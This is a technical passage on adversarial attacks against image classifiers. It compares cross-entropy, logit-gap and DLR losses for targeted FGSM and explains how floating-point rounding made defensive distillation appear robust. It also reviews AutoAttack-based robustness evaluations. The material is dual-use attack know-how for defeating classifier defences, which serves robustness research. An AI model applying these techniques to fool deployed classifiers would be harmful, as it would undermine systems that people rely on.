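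A temperature τ controls the smoothing. Dividing the logits by τ and multiplying the resulting loss by τ reduces the log K in the bound to τ log K. As τ approaches zero, the loss approaches the logit gap whenever a rival's logit exceeds the target's. The logit gap and the target-logit loss are therefore at opposite ends of the temperature scale.

Xie and colleagues point out another link. If r is the strongest rival, and L_r is the cross-entropy for label r, then

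L_t − L_r = (LSE(z) − z_t) − (LSE(z) − z_r) = z_r − z_t

Lowering the logit gap (the strongest rival's logit minus the target's) is the same as lowering the cross-entropy for the target while raising it for the rival, with equal weight on each, because the log-sum-exp terms in the two losses cancel.

### When one rival dominates, and when two are level

For a single pixel, let a_j be the rate at which logit j changes as the pixel gets brighter. Apart from the positive factor 1 − p_t, the cross-entropy gradient entry is

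(a_r − a_t) + sum over the other rivals j of q_j (a_j − a_r)

where q_j is rival j's share of the non-target probability. The first term is the logit-gap entry. The two losses move the pixel the same way unless the second term has the opposite sign and is larger. If r has nearly all the non-target probability, the other shares are close to zero, and disagreement is possible only where a_r and a_t are almost equal.

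In the worked example, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, class A has about 95% of the non-target probability, and the two losses give identical steps.

With logits of 4, 3.9 and 0, cross-entropy weights A and B about 0.52 and 0.47, while the gap still weights them 1 and 0. Suppose a new linear classifier has these logits and only two inputs, with logit gradients of (2, 0.5) for A, (2, −2) for B and (−1, 0) for T. The gap gradient is (3, 0.5), so the attack lowers both inputs. The cross-entropy gradient is about (2.97, −0.68), so the attack lowers the first input and raises the second. With ε = 2 and no limits on the input range, the results are:

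| Loss | Step | Final logits of A, B, T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−, +) | 1, −4.1, 2 | T |
| Logit gap | (−, −) | −1, 3.9, 2 | B |

T's logit ends at 2 with either step. The gap step pushes A's logit well below T's but leaves B's unchanged, because B had no weight in the gradient. The gap step therefore needs an ε above 3.9 to succeed, compared with 1.6 for the cross-entropy step. If B's logit had started at 4.1 instead of 3.9, B would have been the strongest rival, and the gap step would have matched the cross-entropy step. An attack with many small steps can adjust when the strongest rival changes, but FGSM can't because it takes only one step.

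Spreading the weight can also do harm. On ImageNet, if the strongest rival's logit is 5 above those of the other 998 rivals, it gets only about 13% of the weight, and the other 87% goes to classes that may already score below the target. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the strongest rival's logit by 1 relative to the target's but lowers every other rival's by 0.5. A step that lowers cross-entropy will brighten that pixel, even if the strongest rival is the only class still scoring above the target. If the strongest rival led the others by 10, it would have about 96% of the weight, and the step would darken the pixel.

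When the logits are linear in the pixels, the gap step reduces the strongest rival's lead over the target by as much as the ε-ball allows. If the target's logit exceeds those of all the other rivals by the time it equals this one's, no other perturbation could have succeeded with a smaller ε. The logit gap is therefore the better choice when the attacker knows which rival the target will overtake last, while cross-entropy is a hedge against choosing the wrong one.

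### Evidence from attacks with many steps

Experiments with iterated attacks generally favour the gap, though most of them are untargeted. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks designed to resist L-infinity attacks. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With their automatic step-size method, average robust accuracy was 54.00% using cross-entropy and 49.46% using the logit gap.

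The advantage was less consistent in Xie and colleagues' tests. A standard 100-step sign attack was stronger with the gap than with cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR networks. On ImageNet, cross-entropy was stronger on three of 11 networks, and the two losses were within 1.5 percentage points of each other on all but one. It isn't clear whether the results differ between the datasets because of the number of classes or because of the networks themselves.

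Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, identify a drawback of always following the strongest rival in an untargeted attack, which is that the wrong class leading at one step may not be the easiest to reach in the end. They instead ran a separate attack for each of several wrong classes, minimising the correct class's logit minus that wrong class's logit throughout. After 20-step attacks on CIFAR-10, the success rates were 48.27% for cross-entropy, 49.13% for the usual gap to the strongest rival and 51.36% for their method. Trying several classes gives an attack more chances, so the improvement from 49.13% to 51.36% doesn't come from the loss alone.

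A targeted attack would probably gain less from using the gap as the loss than these untargeted attacks did, because a confident network makes cross-entropy's starting gradient small only when the attack is untargeted.

### A gap that ignores the scale of the logits

Doubling all the logits doubles the logit gap, although the classifier's labels stay the same. Croce and Hein worried that extreme scaling could still hide the gradient from an attack, so they divided the gap by another difference between logits. Their targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or targeted DLR, is

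targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

where y is the correct class and z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The attack maximises this quantity, which is the same as minimising the ratio without the minus sign. The formula compares the target with the correct class, which may not be the strongest rival.

With logits of 4, 3.9, 0 and −2, where the first class is correct and the third is the target, the ratio is 4 / (4 − (0 − 2)/2) = 0.8. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the numerator and denominator unchanged, since both are differences. Doubling every logit doubles both, so the ratio is still 0.8. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves cross-entropy unchanged in exact arithmetic, although *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence against which attacks succeeded more often after such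 a shift.

Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits prevents another problem. Croce and Hein's untargeted version divides by the highest logit minus the third-highest. With that denominator, the ratio in this example would be (4 − 0)/(4 − 0), and it would stay at 1 as the target's logit rose, until the ranking changed.

The plain gap already has the part of this invariance that is useful for FGSM. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies the gap's gradient by the same constant, which leaves the signs unchanged, barring rounding. Dividing the gap by a second difference brings extra classes into the gradient, which can be counterproductive when the target is unlikely. Suppose the correct class has the highest logit, 10, the third- and fourth-highest are 5 and 3, and the target's is −2. The gap is 12 and the divisor, 10 minus the mean of 5 and 3, is 6, so the ratio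 is 2. Raising the correct class's logit to 11 lowers the ratio to 13/7, about 1.86, so the loss improves even though the target is further behind.

This happens whenever the correct class has the largest logit and the target's logit is below the average of the third and fourth largest. It may help explain why Gao and colleagues found the plain difference of logits more effective than targeted DLR. The plain difference was the best of the seven ways of scaling the logits that they tried in an iterated attack.

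### What robustness evaluations use now

According to *AttackBench* (2024), most gradient-based attacks use cross-entropy, a difference of logits or DLR. The standard evaluation, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, runs an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, a targeted attack with DLR aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and two attacks of other kinds. Cross-entropy worked best against defences that use randomness, while targeted DLR failed much less severely on the rest.

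AutoAttack remains the basis of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses its results for 186 networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) criticises AutoAttack for testing only one value of ε. Its own algorithm divides a fixed amount of computation among many attacks. For L-infinity attacks, the largest version allocated 3,200 of its 12,000 forward and backward passes to cross-entropy and 4,300 to DLR.

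These evaluations count any wrong label as a success, even when AutoAttack targets a particular class, so they don't show how often attacks using either loss reach the class the attacker chose.

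## Why the gradient is taken before the softmax

Programs that run FGSM usually pass the network's logits to the loss function, not its probabilities. People describe this as taking the gradient "on the logits" or "before the softmax". Both phrases are ambiguous, because cross-entropy itself contains a softmax. An attacker could differentiate any of these:

| Quantity | Where the softmax comes in |
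|---|---|
| log p_t, computed from the logits | Inside the loss, together with the logarithm |
| p_t | At the end of the network, before the attacker differentiates |
| z_t | Nowhere |

Differentiating the target logit z_t ignores the other classes' logits, so it can give a different image from differentiating log p_t, even in exact arithmetic. Differentiating the target probability p_t gives the same FGSM image as differentiating log p_t unless rounding changes the sign of a gradient component, so rounding is the only reason to prefer log p_t to p_t.

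### Probabilities and log-probabilities give the same signs

The derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, so the chain rule gives

∇p_t = p_t ∇log p_t = −p_t ∇L_t

The factor p_t is positive, so it can't change any signs. An attacker who raises p_t therefore takes the same step as one who lowers L_t.

In the worked example with classes A, B and T, the target's probability is 0.017. The two gradients for the four inputs are

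∇log p_T ≈ (−0.49, 1.92, −0.89, −1.50)

∇p_T ≈ (−0.008, 0.033, −0.015, −0.026)

Both give the step (−, +, −, −). An attack that moved the inputs in proportion to the gradient would move them about 58 times as far with log p_T.

### A single step from random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues took the gradient of the probability itself in an appendix to their 2014 paper. They wanted to make images of pure noise that a convolutional network, which they had trained on CIFAR-10, would confidently assign to a chosen class i. They drew a random image x from a Gaussian distribution and added ε∇p(y = i | x).

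One such step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks, but it worked 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. An attacker who fails can draw new noise and try again, so even an airplane takes about four attempts.

The frog result isn't very impressive, because the network already classified many noise images as frogs. Without any step, it gave some class a probability above 0.5 on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. That class was frog for about half of those images and never truck or airplane, so the step achieved much more for trucks.

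It is unclear whether this was a sign step, because the formula in the text adds the gradient itself, while the caption to the sample images describes a gradient sign step. This matters because the plain gradient of p_i shrinks along with p_i, but its sign doesn't. Either way, the experiment shows that differentiating the probability can work when the probability isn't extremely small. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the success rate might fall on datasets with more classes, where the step is more likely to raise some other class by accident.

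### What happens when a probability rounds to zero

Neural networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits and have a smallest positive value. Yu and colleagues report that exp(−u) becomes exactly zero at u of about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. Some systems treat the smallest 32-bit numbers as zero, which lowers the 32-bit limit to about 87.

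Suppose we multiply all the logits in the worked example by 100, so that A, B and T have logits of 400, 100 and 0. The classifier still gives every input the same label as before. T's probability is now about 10^−174, which a 32-bit number can only store as 0. The derivatives with respect to the logits are then:

| Quantity | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L_T, computed from the logits | 1 | 0 | −1 |

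Every entry of ∇p_T is zero, so the sign step does not change the image. The cross-entropy gradient still points away from A and towards T, and its step is still (−, +, −, −).

Taking the logarithm after the probability has rounded to zero doesn't help. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and the backward pass then multiplies an infinite derivative by a derivative of zero, which is undefined. Some programs avoid this by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum before taking the logarithm, but the derivative of a fixed minimum is zero, so the attack still does nothing.

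The logit version needs a precaution too, because exp(400) is far too large for a 32-bit number. The usual solution is to subtract the largest logit, z_max, from all of them first:

log p_t = (z_t − z_max) − log sum_k exp(z_k − z_max)

Subtracting the maximum logit from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the shifted logits are 0, −300 and −400. Their exponentials round to 1, 0 and 0, so the logarithm of the sum is 0 and log p_T is −400. The loss keeps its value of 400 even though p_T itself rounds to 0, because the target's shifted logit enters log p_T directly, without being exponentiated. According to Barron and colleagues, JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow all subtract the maximum.

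B's weight should be about exp(−300), but it also rounds to 0. All the weight is then on the strongest rival, so the cross-entropy step is exactly the step for the logit gap.

### Applying the softmax twice

Some libraries' loss functions take logits, and others take probabilities or log-probabilities. PyTorch's `cross_entropy` function takes logits and applies the log-softmax itself, while its `nll_loss` function takes log-probabilities. Keras's categorical cross-entropy takes probabilities by default but has an option for logits. If a network ends with a softmax and the programmer passes its output to a function that takes logits, the program applies the softmax twice. This raises no error, because any list of probabilities is also a valid list of logits.

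The loss is then

LSE(p) − p_t

in place of LSE(z) − z_t. In the original worked example, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, this changes the weights on the three logit gradients:

| Loss | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cross-entropy | 0.936 | 0.047 | −0.983 |
| Softmax applied twice | 0.036 | −0.013 | −0.022 |

B's weight has become negative, so the attack pushes up B's logit as well as T's. The second softmax takes 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 as logits, which are so close together that the three classes get probabilities of roughly 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. As with the probability gap, moving probability away from A now lowers the loss even if it goes to B.

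The mistake doesn't change the FGSM image in this example, since all four signs stay the same. It does change the image in the two-input example, where the logits for A, B and T were 4, 3.9 and 0. The weights there become about 0.0104, 0.0005 and −0.0108, so B has almost no influence although its logit is only 0.1 below A's. The attack lowers both inputs, and with ε = 2 the classifier outputs B. With the correct cross-entropy gradient, the attack raises the second input and the classifier outputs T.

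A double softmax also brings back vanishing gradients, because every weight contains a factor of the corresponding probability. With logits of 400, 100 and 0, all three weights round to zero.

The mistake can show up in the value of the loss. With 1,000 classes, LSE(p) − p_t always lies between about 5.91 and 6.91, even when the network gives the target a probability of almost 1. Correct cross-entropy can fall almost to 0 and has no upper limit. Applying the log-softmax a second time, however, changes nothing, because the exponentials of log-probabilities already add up to 1.

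### Defensive distillation

A defence from 2015 made rounding errors like these common. Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation as a way of training networks to resist adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner describe the procedure:

1. Train a network on ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a high temperature.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
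3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, still at that temperature.
4. Use the second network with a temperature of 1.

During training, the network has to produce larger logits to make up for the division. Once the division stops, these large logits go straight into the softmax. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits and found that the sum averaged 5.8 across images for an ordinary network (standard deviation 6.4) and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100 (standard deviation 457). In most cases, the probabilities of the wrong classes rounded to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradient.

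In the defence's original experiments on handwritten digits, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner later attacked distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 using the logit gap, and succeeded on every image. They also found that the older L-BFGS search works again if the attacker divides the logits by the temperature before computing cross-entropy.

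Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, provide further evidence that the size of the logits is what matters. They left out the second network and trained only one at a high temperature, then set the temperature to 1 and attacked it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was as accurate and as resistant to attack as a network that had gone through the full procedure.

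Using logits doesn't guarantee that an attack will work, though. Carlini and Wagner discuss two versions of JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time. The version that uses probabilities fails on distilled networks because of rounding. The version that uses logits fails because it gives changes in all classes' logits equal weight. It rejects a pixel change that raises the target's logit by 10 if the change also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. Cross-entropy avoids this mistake by giving such a class a weight close to zero.

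### Does FGSM work on a distilled network?

Published results conflict on this point. Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM initially fails on distilled networks because the gradients are almost always zero. Dividing the logits by the temperature made L-BFGS work, but they report that it doesn't do the same for FGSM. They cite a follow-up paper by Papernot and colleagues for this finding, give no success rates and say they can't explain it.

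The result is strange because the division should remove the rounding problem. Dividing shrinks the distilled network's logits to an ordinary size without changing its labels.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the effect of FGSM on distilled networks depends on whether the attack is targeted. They distilled networks at a temperature of 50 on MNIST, house numbers from street photographs, and letters in many typefaces. On the digits and the letters, untargeted FGSM usually left the images unchanged because its gradient had rounded to zero. The distilled networks lost their apparent resistance when the perturbations came from a different network. They were also vulnerable when FGSM targeted the next digit up, since the gradients then no longer vanished.

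Katzir and Elovici then tested the simplest case, with only two of the ten digits. They distilled a network at a temperature of 30, which made its logits roughly 15 times larger. Untargeted FGSM left most images correctly classified, while the targeted sign step changed most of the predicted labels.

With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical in exact arithmetic, so rounding must cause the difference. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 60 and the other class −60. The untargeted loss gives the two logits weights of about exp(−120), which round to 0, while the targeted loss gives them weights of 1 and −1. Katzir and Elovici explain their result with the same limits, 0 for the untargeted gradient and −1 for the target's logit.

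| | Carlini and Wagner | Ross and Doshi-Velez | Katzir and Elovici |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Targeted FGSM | Fails | Works | Works |
| Evidence | Images that reach the chosen class | Drop in accuracy | Plots of the logits |

The temperatures are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because a higher temperature makes the network more confident, which pushes the targeted weights closer to 1 and −1. The way the programs computed the loss is a more likely cause. Carlini and Wagner write FGSM in its targeted form, and the gradient of targeted cross-entropy shouldn't vanish if the program computes it from the logits. They attribute the zero gradients they saw to the output of the full network, including the softmax, rounding to zero. Their program would have produced those gradients if it computed the probabilities first and then the loss.

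Neither of the later papers addresses the failure after rescaling. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured accuracy, so they counted any wrong label as a success, and Katzir and Elovici gave no success rates. A single step can miss the chosen class for reasons unrelated to rounding. But distilled networks aren't generally resistant to sign steps, since perturbations computed on other networks cause them to misclassify inputs. The reported failure remains unexplained and is weak evidence against computing FGSM from the logits.

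Katzir and Elovici argue more broadly that targeted attacks use the same gradient as training, so a defence can block them only by making the network unable to learn. The two gradients do start from the same kind of logit weights, p − e_t. But a defence can work without making the gradient vanish, by training the network so that no change within the ε-ball moves the logits far enough to change the label. The gradient would still put a weight of nearly −1 on an unlikely target's logit.

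### Large logits in later defences

The same problem can arise without distillation. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network that another team had published in 2019 as resistant to attack. They ran an untargeted attack of 100 sign steps with cross-entropy and an ε of 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With undivided logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits alone made the attack much more effective.

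Their other tests show how misleading the original result was. The network correctly classified 81.30% of unaltered images, 78.94% under cross-entropy attacks, and only about 40% under attacks that used the logit gap. The cross-entropy result was the same for every step size and for their automatic method, as we would expect if those attacks left most images unchanged.

Yu and colleagues later attacked the same network with cross-entropy after rescaling the logits at each step. Rescaling lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 79.12% to 40.12%, close to the 40.07% they got with the logit gap. Cross-entropy's poor result on this network therefore had little to do with how it weights the competing classes.

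On most other networks, rescaling improved their attack by 3 percentage points or less. Yu and colleagues also attribute these gains to smaller rounding errors, but the evidence is weaker. Dividing the logits also spreads the gradient's weight over more rival classes, which can change the gradient's signs even in exact arithmetic.

Their method divides the logits by the gap between the highest two and multiplies them by a number t, which they choose to minimise a bound on the relative error. For an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, the best t is a compromise, because larger logits give larger input gradients but also make the factor 1 − p_y smaller. With two classes, the formula gives a t of about 1.28, which is also the ideal gap between the logits.

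A targeted attacker doesn't face this trade-off before the attack succeeds. The corresponding factor, the highest probability minus the target's, grows with the scale of the logits, so the bound keeps improving until some exponentials round to zero. By this measure, the targeted gradient is more accurate at the start of the attack when the network is very confident.

The bound assumes that the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic can be as large as 2^−23, or about 0.0000001, however small the gradient is. But floating-point rounding error normally shrinks with the number being stored, so a computer can store 0.000000000001 with as many significant digits as 1. The assumption is realistic mainly when the gradient is computed by subtracting two numbers close to 1.

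### The missing entry in standard code

Standard cross-entropy code performs that kind of subtraction, because the derivative with respect to the labelled class's logit is p_y − 1, and p_y is almost 1 when the network is confident. Barron and colleagues examine what happens as m, the label's margin over the other classes, grows.

After the code subtracts the largest logit, the denominator of the softmax is 1 + exp(−m). A 32-bit number close to 1 can't register an addition smaller than about 0.00000006. Once m passes 16.6, the denominator rounds to exactly 1, so p_y is also 1 and the derivative p_y − 1 is 0. The limit is about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. (Yu and colleagues' 16-bit limit is also 16.6, because 2^−24 happens to be both the smallest positive number in their format and the point at which an addition to 1 disappears in 32-bit arithmetic.)

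The derivatives for the other classes remain accurate at much larger margins, until m reaches about 88, because the code computes them directly from exp(z_j − z_y) without subtracting from 1. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is the label, the margin is about 17.3. Standard code returns 0 for both the loss and the label's derivative, but the other two derivatives are still positive.

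An attacker who uses the same code gets the same error. Which attack it affects depends on the label in the loss:

| Attack | Before success | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, with the correct label | Loses the label's entry if its margin is above 16.6 | Accurate |
| Targeted, with the target label | Accurate | Loses the target's entry once its margin passes 16.6 |

An untargeted attack can therefore go wrong at its first step, even though its gradient isn't zero. The correct class has dropped out, so the attack only tries to raise the logits of the wrong classes. Multiplying the logits in the worked example by 10 gives 40, 10 and 0, and A's margin is about 30. With ε = 1, the untargeted attack on A gives:

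| Arithmetic | Step | Final logits of A, B, T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (−, +, −, +) | 5, 10, −15 | B |
| Standard 32-bit | (+, +, +, +) | 65, 30, 15 | A |

The rounded step raises B's logit by 20 but A's by 25, so it moves the classifier further from making a mistake. Someone testing the network might take this for resistance. Checking for zero gradients wouldn't reveal the problem, because all four entries are non-zero. A better check is to add up the derivatives with respect to the logits, which should come to zero, and compare the total with the size of the individual entries.

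The targeted attack on the same classifier has weights of about 1 for A and −1 for T, with or without rounding. Its step is (−, +, −, −), which gives final logits of −5, −10 and 5, so the classifier outputs T. Only an iterated attack can reach a point where the target's weight disappears, and its steps would then be chosen only to lower the rivals' logits, not to raise the target's.

The bfloat16 margin of 5.5 corresponds to a probability of about 99.6%, which many ordinary images exceed. An untargeted attacker who computes the loss in this format could therefore often lose the correct class's entry, even on networks not designed to resist attack.

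Barron and colleagues fix the problem by leaving the labelled class out of the sum and computing the loss as log(1 + exp(−m)), using a function that stays accurate when exp(−m) is tiny. The derivative for the label's logit is then minus the sum of the other derivatives, so it stays nonzero as long as any of them does. For an untargeted attacker who wants the true cross-entropy step, this seems better than dividing the logits, which changes how the gradient weights the other classes. It doesn't help once the exponentials themselves round to zero, as they did with the distilled networks.

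The first published version of their code produced undefined gradients when all the logits but one were effectively minus infinity. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, identified this fault and proposed a more robust softmax. Maaz also showed that simple automated tests, which generate random inputs and check that a stated property holds for each, can find the original rounding errors in the standard libraries.

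## Whether one step reaches the chosen class

An FGSM step can miss the chosen class even when rounding does no harm, because the signs in the step are correct only at the original image.

### How often the target wins

Carlini and Wagner measured this on ordinary, undefended networks, and they defined success generously. For each image and target, they searched for the smallest ε at which the step produced the target label, and recorded a failure only if no value worked. An attacker who fixes ε in advance can't beat these rates and will usually do worse. The table gives ε on the 0 to 1 scale, averaged over the successes:

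| Images | Target | FGSM success | FGSM ε | Iterated success | Iterated ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 100% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.14 |
| MNIST | Random | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 |
| MNIST | Hardest | 0% | – | 100% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 99% | 0.015 | 100% | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 51% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 1% | 0.34 | 100% | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | Any wrong class | 100% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.004 |
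| ImageNet | Random | 2% | 0.064 | 99% | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 0% | – | 98% | 0.03 |

On MNIST, every image had at least one digit that no single step could reach. The last row of the table may also show results for the hardest target class. It is labelled "least likely", but the text describes choosing 100 ImageNet classes at random and reporting the hardest of them.

Steps averaging one grey level were enough to make Inception v3 misclassify every ImageNet photograph. FGSM failed to reach a randomly chosen target class on 98% of the photographs at every ε. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because the iterated attack takes its first step from the same gradient and would never have left the original image if that gradient had rounded to zero.

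### Lost accuracy and reached targets

The one-step attack on the least likely class looks much stronger in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, where it cut the accuracy of an Inception v3 network from 78.4% to 30.8% at an ε of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. The paper also gives the network's accuracy under the iterated version of the attack:

| ε (0 to 255 scale) | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after iterated steps |
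|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

These figures measure how many images kept the correct label, not how many received the least likely one. Carlini and Wagner's result of 0% on the same type of network suggests that very few of the images that lost the correct label were classified as the target.

Stepping towards the least likely class caused misclassification at least as often as stepping away from the correct class. The targeted step gave error rates of 69% to 73%, while the same paper reports 63% to 69% for untargeted FGSM. This is plausible because the targeted step is meant to lower the correct class's logit as well as raise the target's, and lowering the correct logit can be enough to change the label even if the target's logit is still far below the highest.

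### Why the step misses

If the logits were linear in the pixels, we could calculate when the target would catch up with the leading class r. With the step that closes their gap fastest, the ε needed is

(z_r − z_t) / ‖∇(z_r − z_t)‖_1

In the worked example with four inputs, the gap is 4 and the absolute entries of its gradient add up to 5, so ε is 4/5 = 0.8, as found earlier. An unlikely target usually starts with a large gap, so it needs a long step. The gradient can change more over a long step, so some signs that were right at the start are wrong by the end.

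A third class can also overtake the target, even if the logits are perfectly linear. Take a classifier with the usual starting logits of 4, 1 and 0 for A, B and T, but with only two inputs:

| Class | Logit | Change per unit of input 1 | Change per unit of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| T | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient of the target cross-entropy is about (−2.86, 0.37), so the attack raises the first input and lowers the second. Lowering the second input slightly reduces the logit of A, which has 94% of the probability, but it raises B's logit quickly. After a step of size ε, B's logit is 1 + 2ε and T's is ε. B's logit is higher for every ε, so this attack would count as a failure even under Carlini and Wagner's generous rule. Raising the first input by 1.5 and leaving the second alone would reach T, with logits of 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for T.

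A step can also go too far, because the target's logit in a deep network may rise and then fall. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) points out that the noise in a one-step attack is difficult to calibrate, so the attack may add more than necessary. The accuracy figures above show a small overshoot, since doubling ε from 8 to 16 gave some images their correct label back. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* reports that accuracy under untargeted FGSM stays roughly level up to an ε of 32 and approaches zero only at 128, where people can't recognise the images either.

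Overshooting probably explains few of the failures Carlini and Wagner reported, because their search over ε would have found a shorter step in the same direction if one had worked. For most ImageNet targets, the direction must have been wrong.

### Recomputing the gradient

The iterated attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* divides the move into small steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

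x_0 = x

x_(n+1) = clip(x_n − α sign(∇L_t(x_n)))

Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. The paper uses a step size α of one grey level and takes either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever is fewer. This gives 10 steps for an ε of 8 and 20 for an ε of 16, enough for a pixel to change by the full ε with a few steps to spare.

In the two-input example, with ε = 1.5 and a step size of 0.1, the results are:

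| Attack | Change to inputs 1 and 2 | Final logits of A, B, T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | +1.5, −1.5 | 0.25, 4, 1.5 | B |
| 15 small steps | +1.5, +0.5 | 1.25, 0, 1.5 | T |

The small steps start in the same direction as the single step. After four of them, B has more than a quarter of A's probability, which is enough to flip the sign for the second input. From then on, the attack mostly raises that input, which brings B's probability back down.

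Recomputing the gradient therefore updates both the weights on the rivals and the effect of each pixel on the logits. A pixel can also reverse direction and finish inside its range instead of at the edge. This lets the attack benefit from a larger ε. When ε rose from 2 to 16, accuracy on Inception v3 fell from 23.3% to 0.7% under the iterated attack but hardly changed under the one-step attack.

The iterated images worked less well on other networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* took images that fooled one Inception v3 network at an ε of 16 and tested them on a second, trained from a different random start. The second network misclassified 56% of the untargeted FGSM images but only 13% of the iterated least-likely-class images. The researchers suggest that iterated attacks overfit to the network they were computed on. These rates count any wrong label, so they don't show that one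 step is better at making another network predict the chosen class.

### A theorem on the targeted step

Dou, Osher and Wang (2018) say in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* that, within a specific regime, targeted FGSM can make any convolutional ReLU network assign any image to any chosen class. Their theorem is weaker than this claim, so it need not contradict the success rates of 2% and 0%.

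It covers networks made of linear or convolutional layers with ReLU units between them and a softmax at the end. It assumes that no entry of the input gradient is zero and that no unit's input is exactly zero. It also assumes that ε is small enough for every unit to stay on or off throughout the step, and the proof needs ε to be small enough that no gradient entry changes sign. Under these conditions,

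L_t(x′) ≤ L_t(x)

The loss for the target doesn't rise, but the theorem gives no minimum for how far it falls. The target can also become more probable without becoming the most probable class.

For a network with a single linear layer, Dou and colleagues give an explicit limit on ε. In this report's notation, with w_ji for the rate at which logit j changes with input i, it is

ε < (1/‖W‖_∞) × min over i of log(1 + |g_i| / sum_j p_j |w_ji − w_ti|)

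Here ‖W‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute rates for any one class. In the four-input example, class A has the largest sum, 4.5, so the limit on ε is about 0.14. A step of that size raises T's probability from 1.7% to 3.4%, while A still has 90%. The attack doesn't succeed until ε passes 0.8, well outside the range the theorem covers.

The untargeted theorem for the same one-layer network holds for any ε, because a step in a direction that increases a convex loss can't end at a lower loss than it started. The targeted method steps in a direction that decreases the loss, so a large step can pass the minimum and increase the loss again.

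In a deep network, the condition on the ReLU units is probably the more restrictive one, because with so many units, some are likely to be close to switching. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions, so the condition fails for steps like those they tested.

Dou and colleagues also tried to make a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 classify cats as dogs, but they used ten steps instead of one. The success rate rose with step size up to 0.015, then fell. With the step size fixed at 0.02, the success rate kept rising with more steps. Both results fit the theorem's emphasis on small steps, but neither measures how often one step succeeds.

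### How linear networks are at this distance

For a more direct measurement, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, tracked how the gradient changes on the way across the ball. They divided each move into 100 equal parts and calculated

‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖

where N is the network's output and v is the part of the move completed so far. They did this for a CIFAR-100 network with ε = 8/255 and an ImageNet network with ε = 4/255.

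The gradient hardly changed when the input moved in a random direction. When the input moved along the gradient, each hundredth of the move also changed the gradient very little, but these changes added up to a much larger total. The average total was about the same for both networks, although the ImageNet images had nearly 50 times as many input values. In several examples, the logits stayed close to their straight-line predictions all the way to an adversarial image.

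These results support the linear view more than FGSM's targeted success rates do. This may be because both networks had been trained to resist attack, which often makes a network more linear near its training images. Melamed and colleagues also found an image whose logits looked less linear on the way to its adversarial version, and suggest that this happens when an adversarial example is hard to find. If so, the linear approximation would work poorly for an unlikely target.

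The first gradient may still help an attacker choose a target. Melamed and colleagues rank the possible target classes by the logit gap divided by the L2 norm of the gap's gradient, which they compare to dividing a distance by a speed. They calculate this at the original image for the 100 highest-scoring classes, then run a 100-step attack toward each of the nine that rank best. On one ImageNet network, accuracy under attack was 59.84%, compared with 59.94% when they chose the nine classes by logit alone. The improvement is small, but the ranking included successful targets that the usual method misses, such as classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

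### Training on target-class steps

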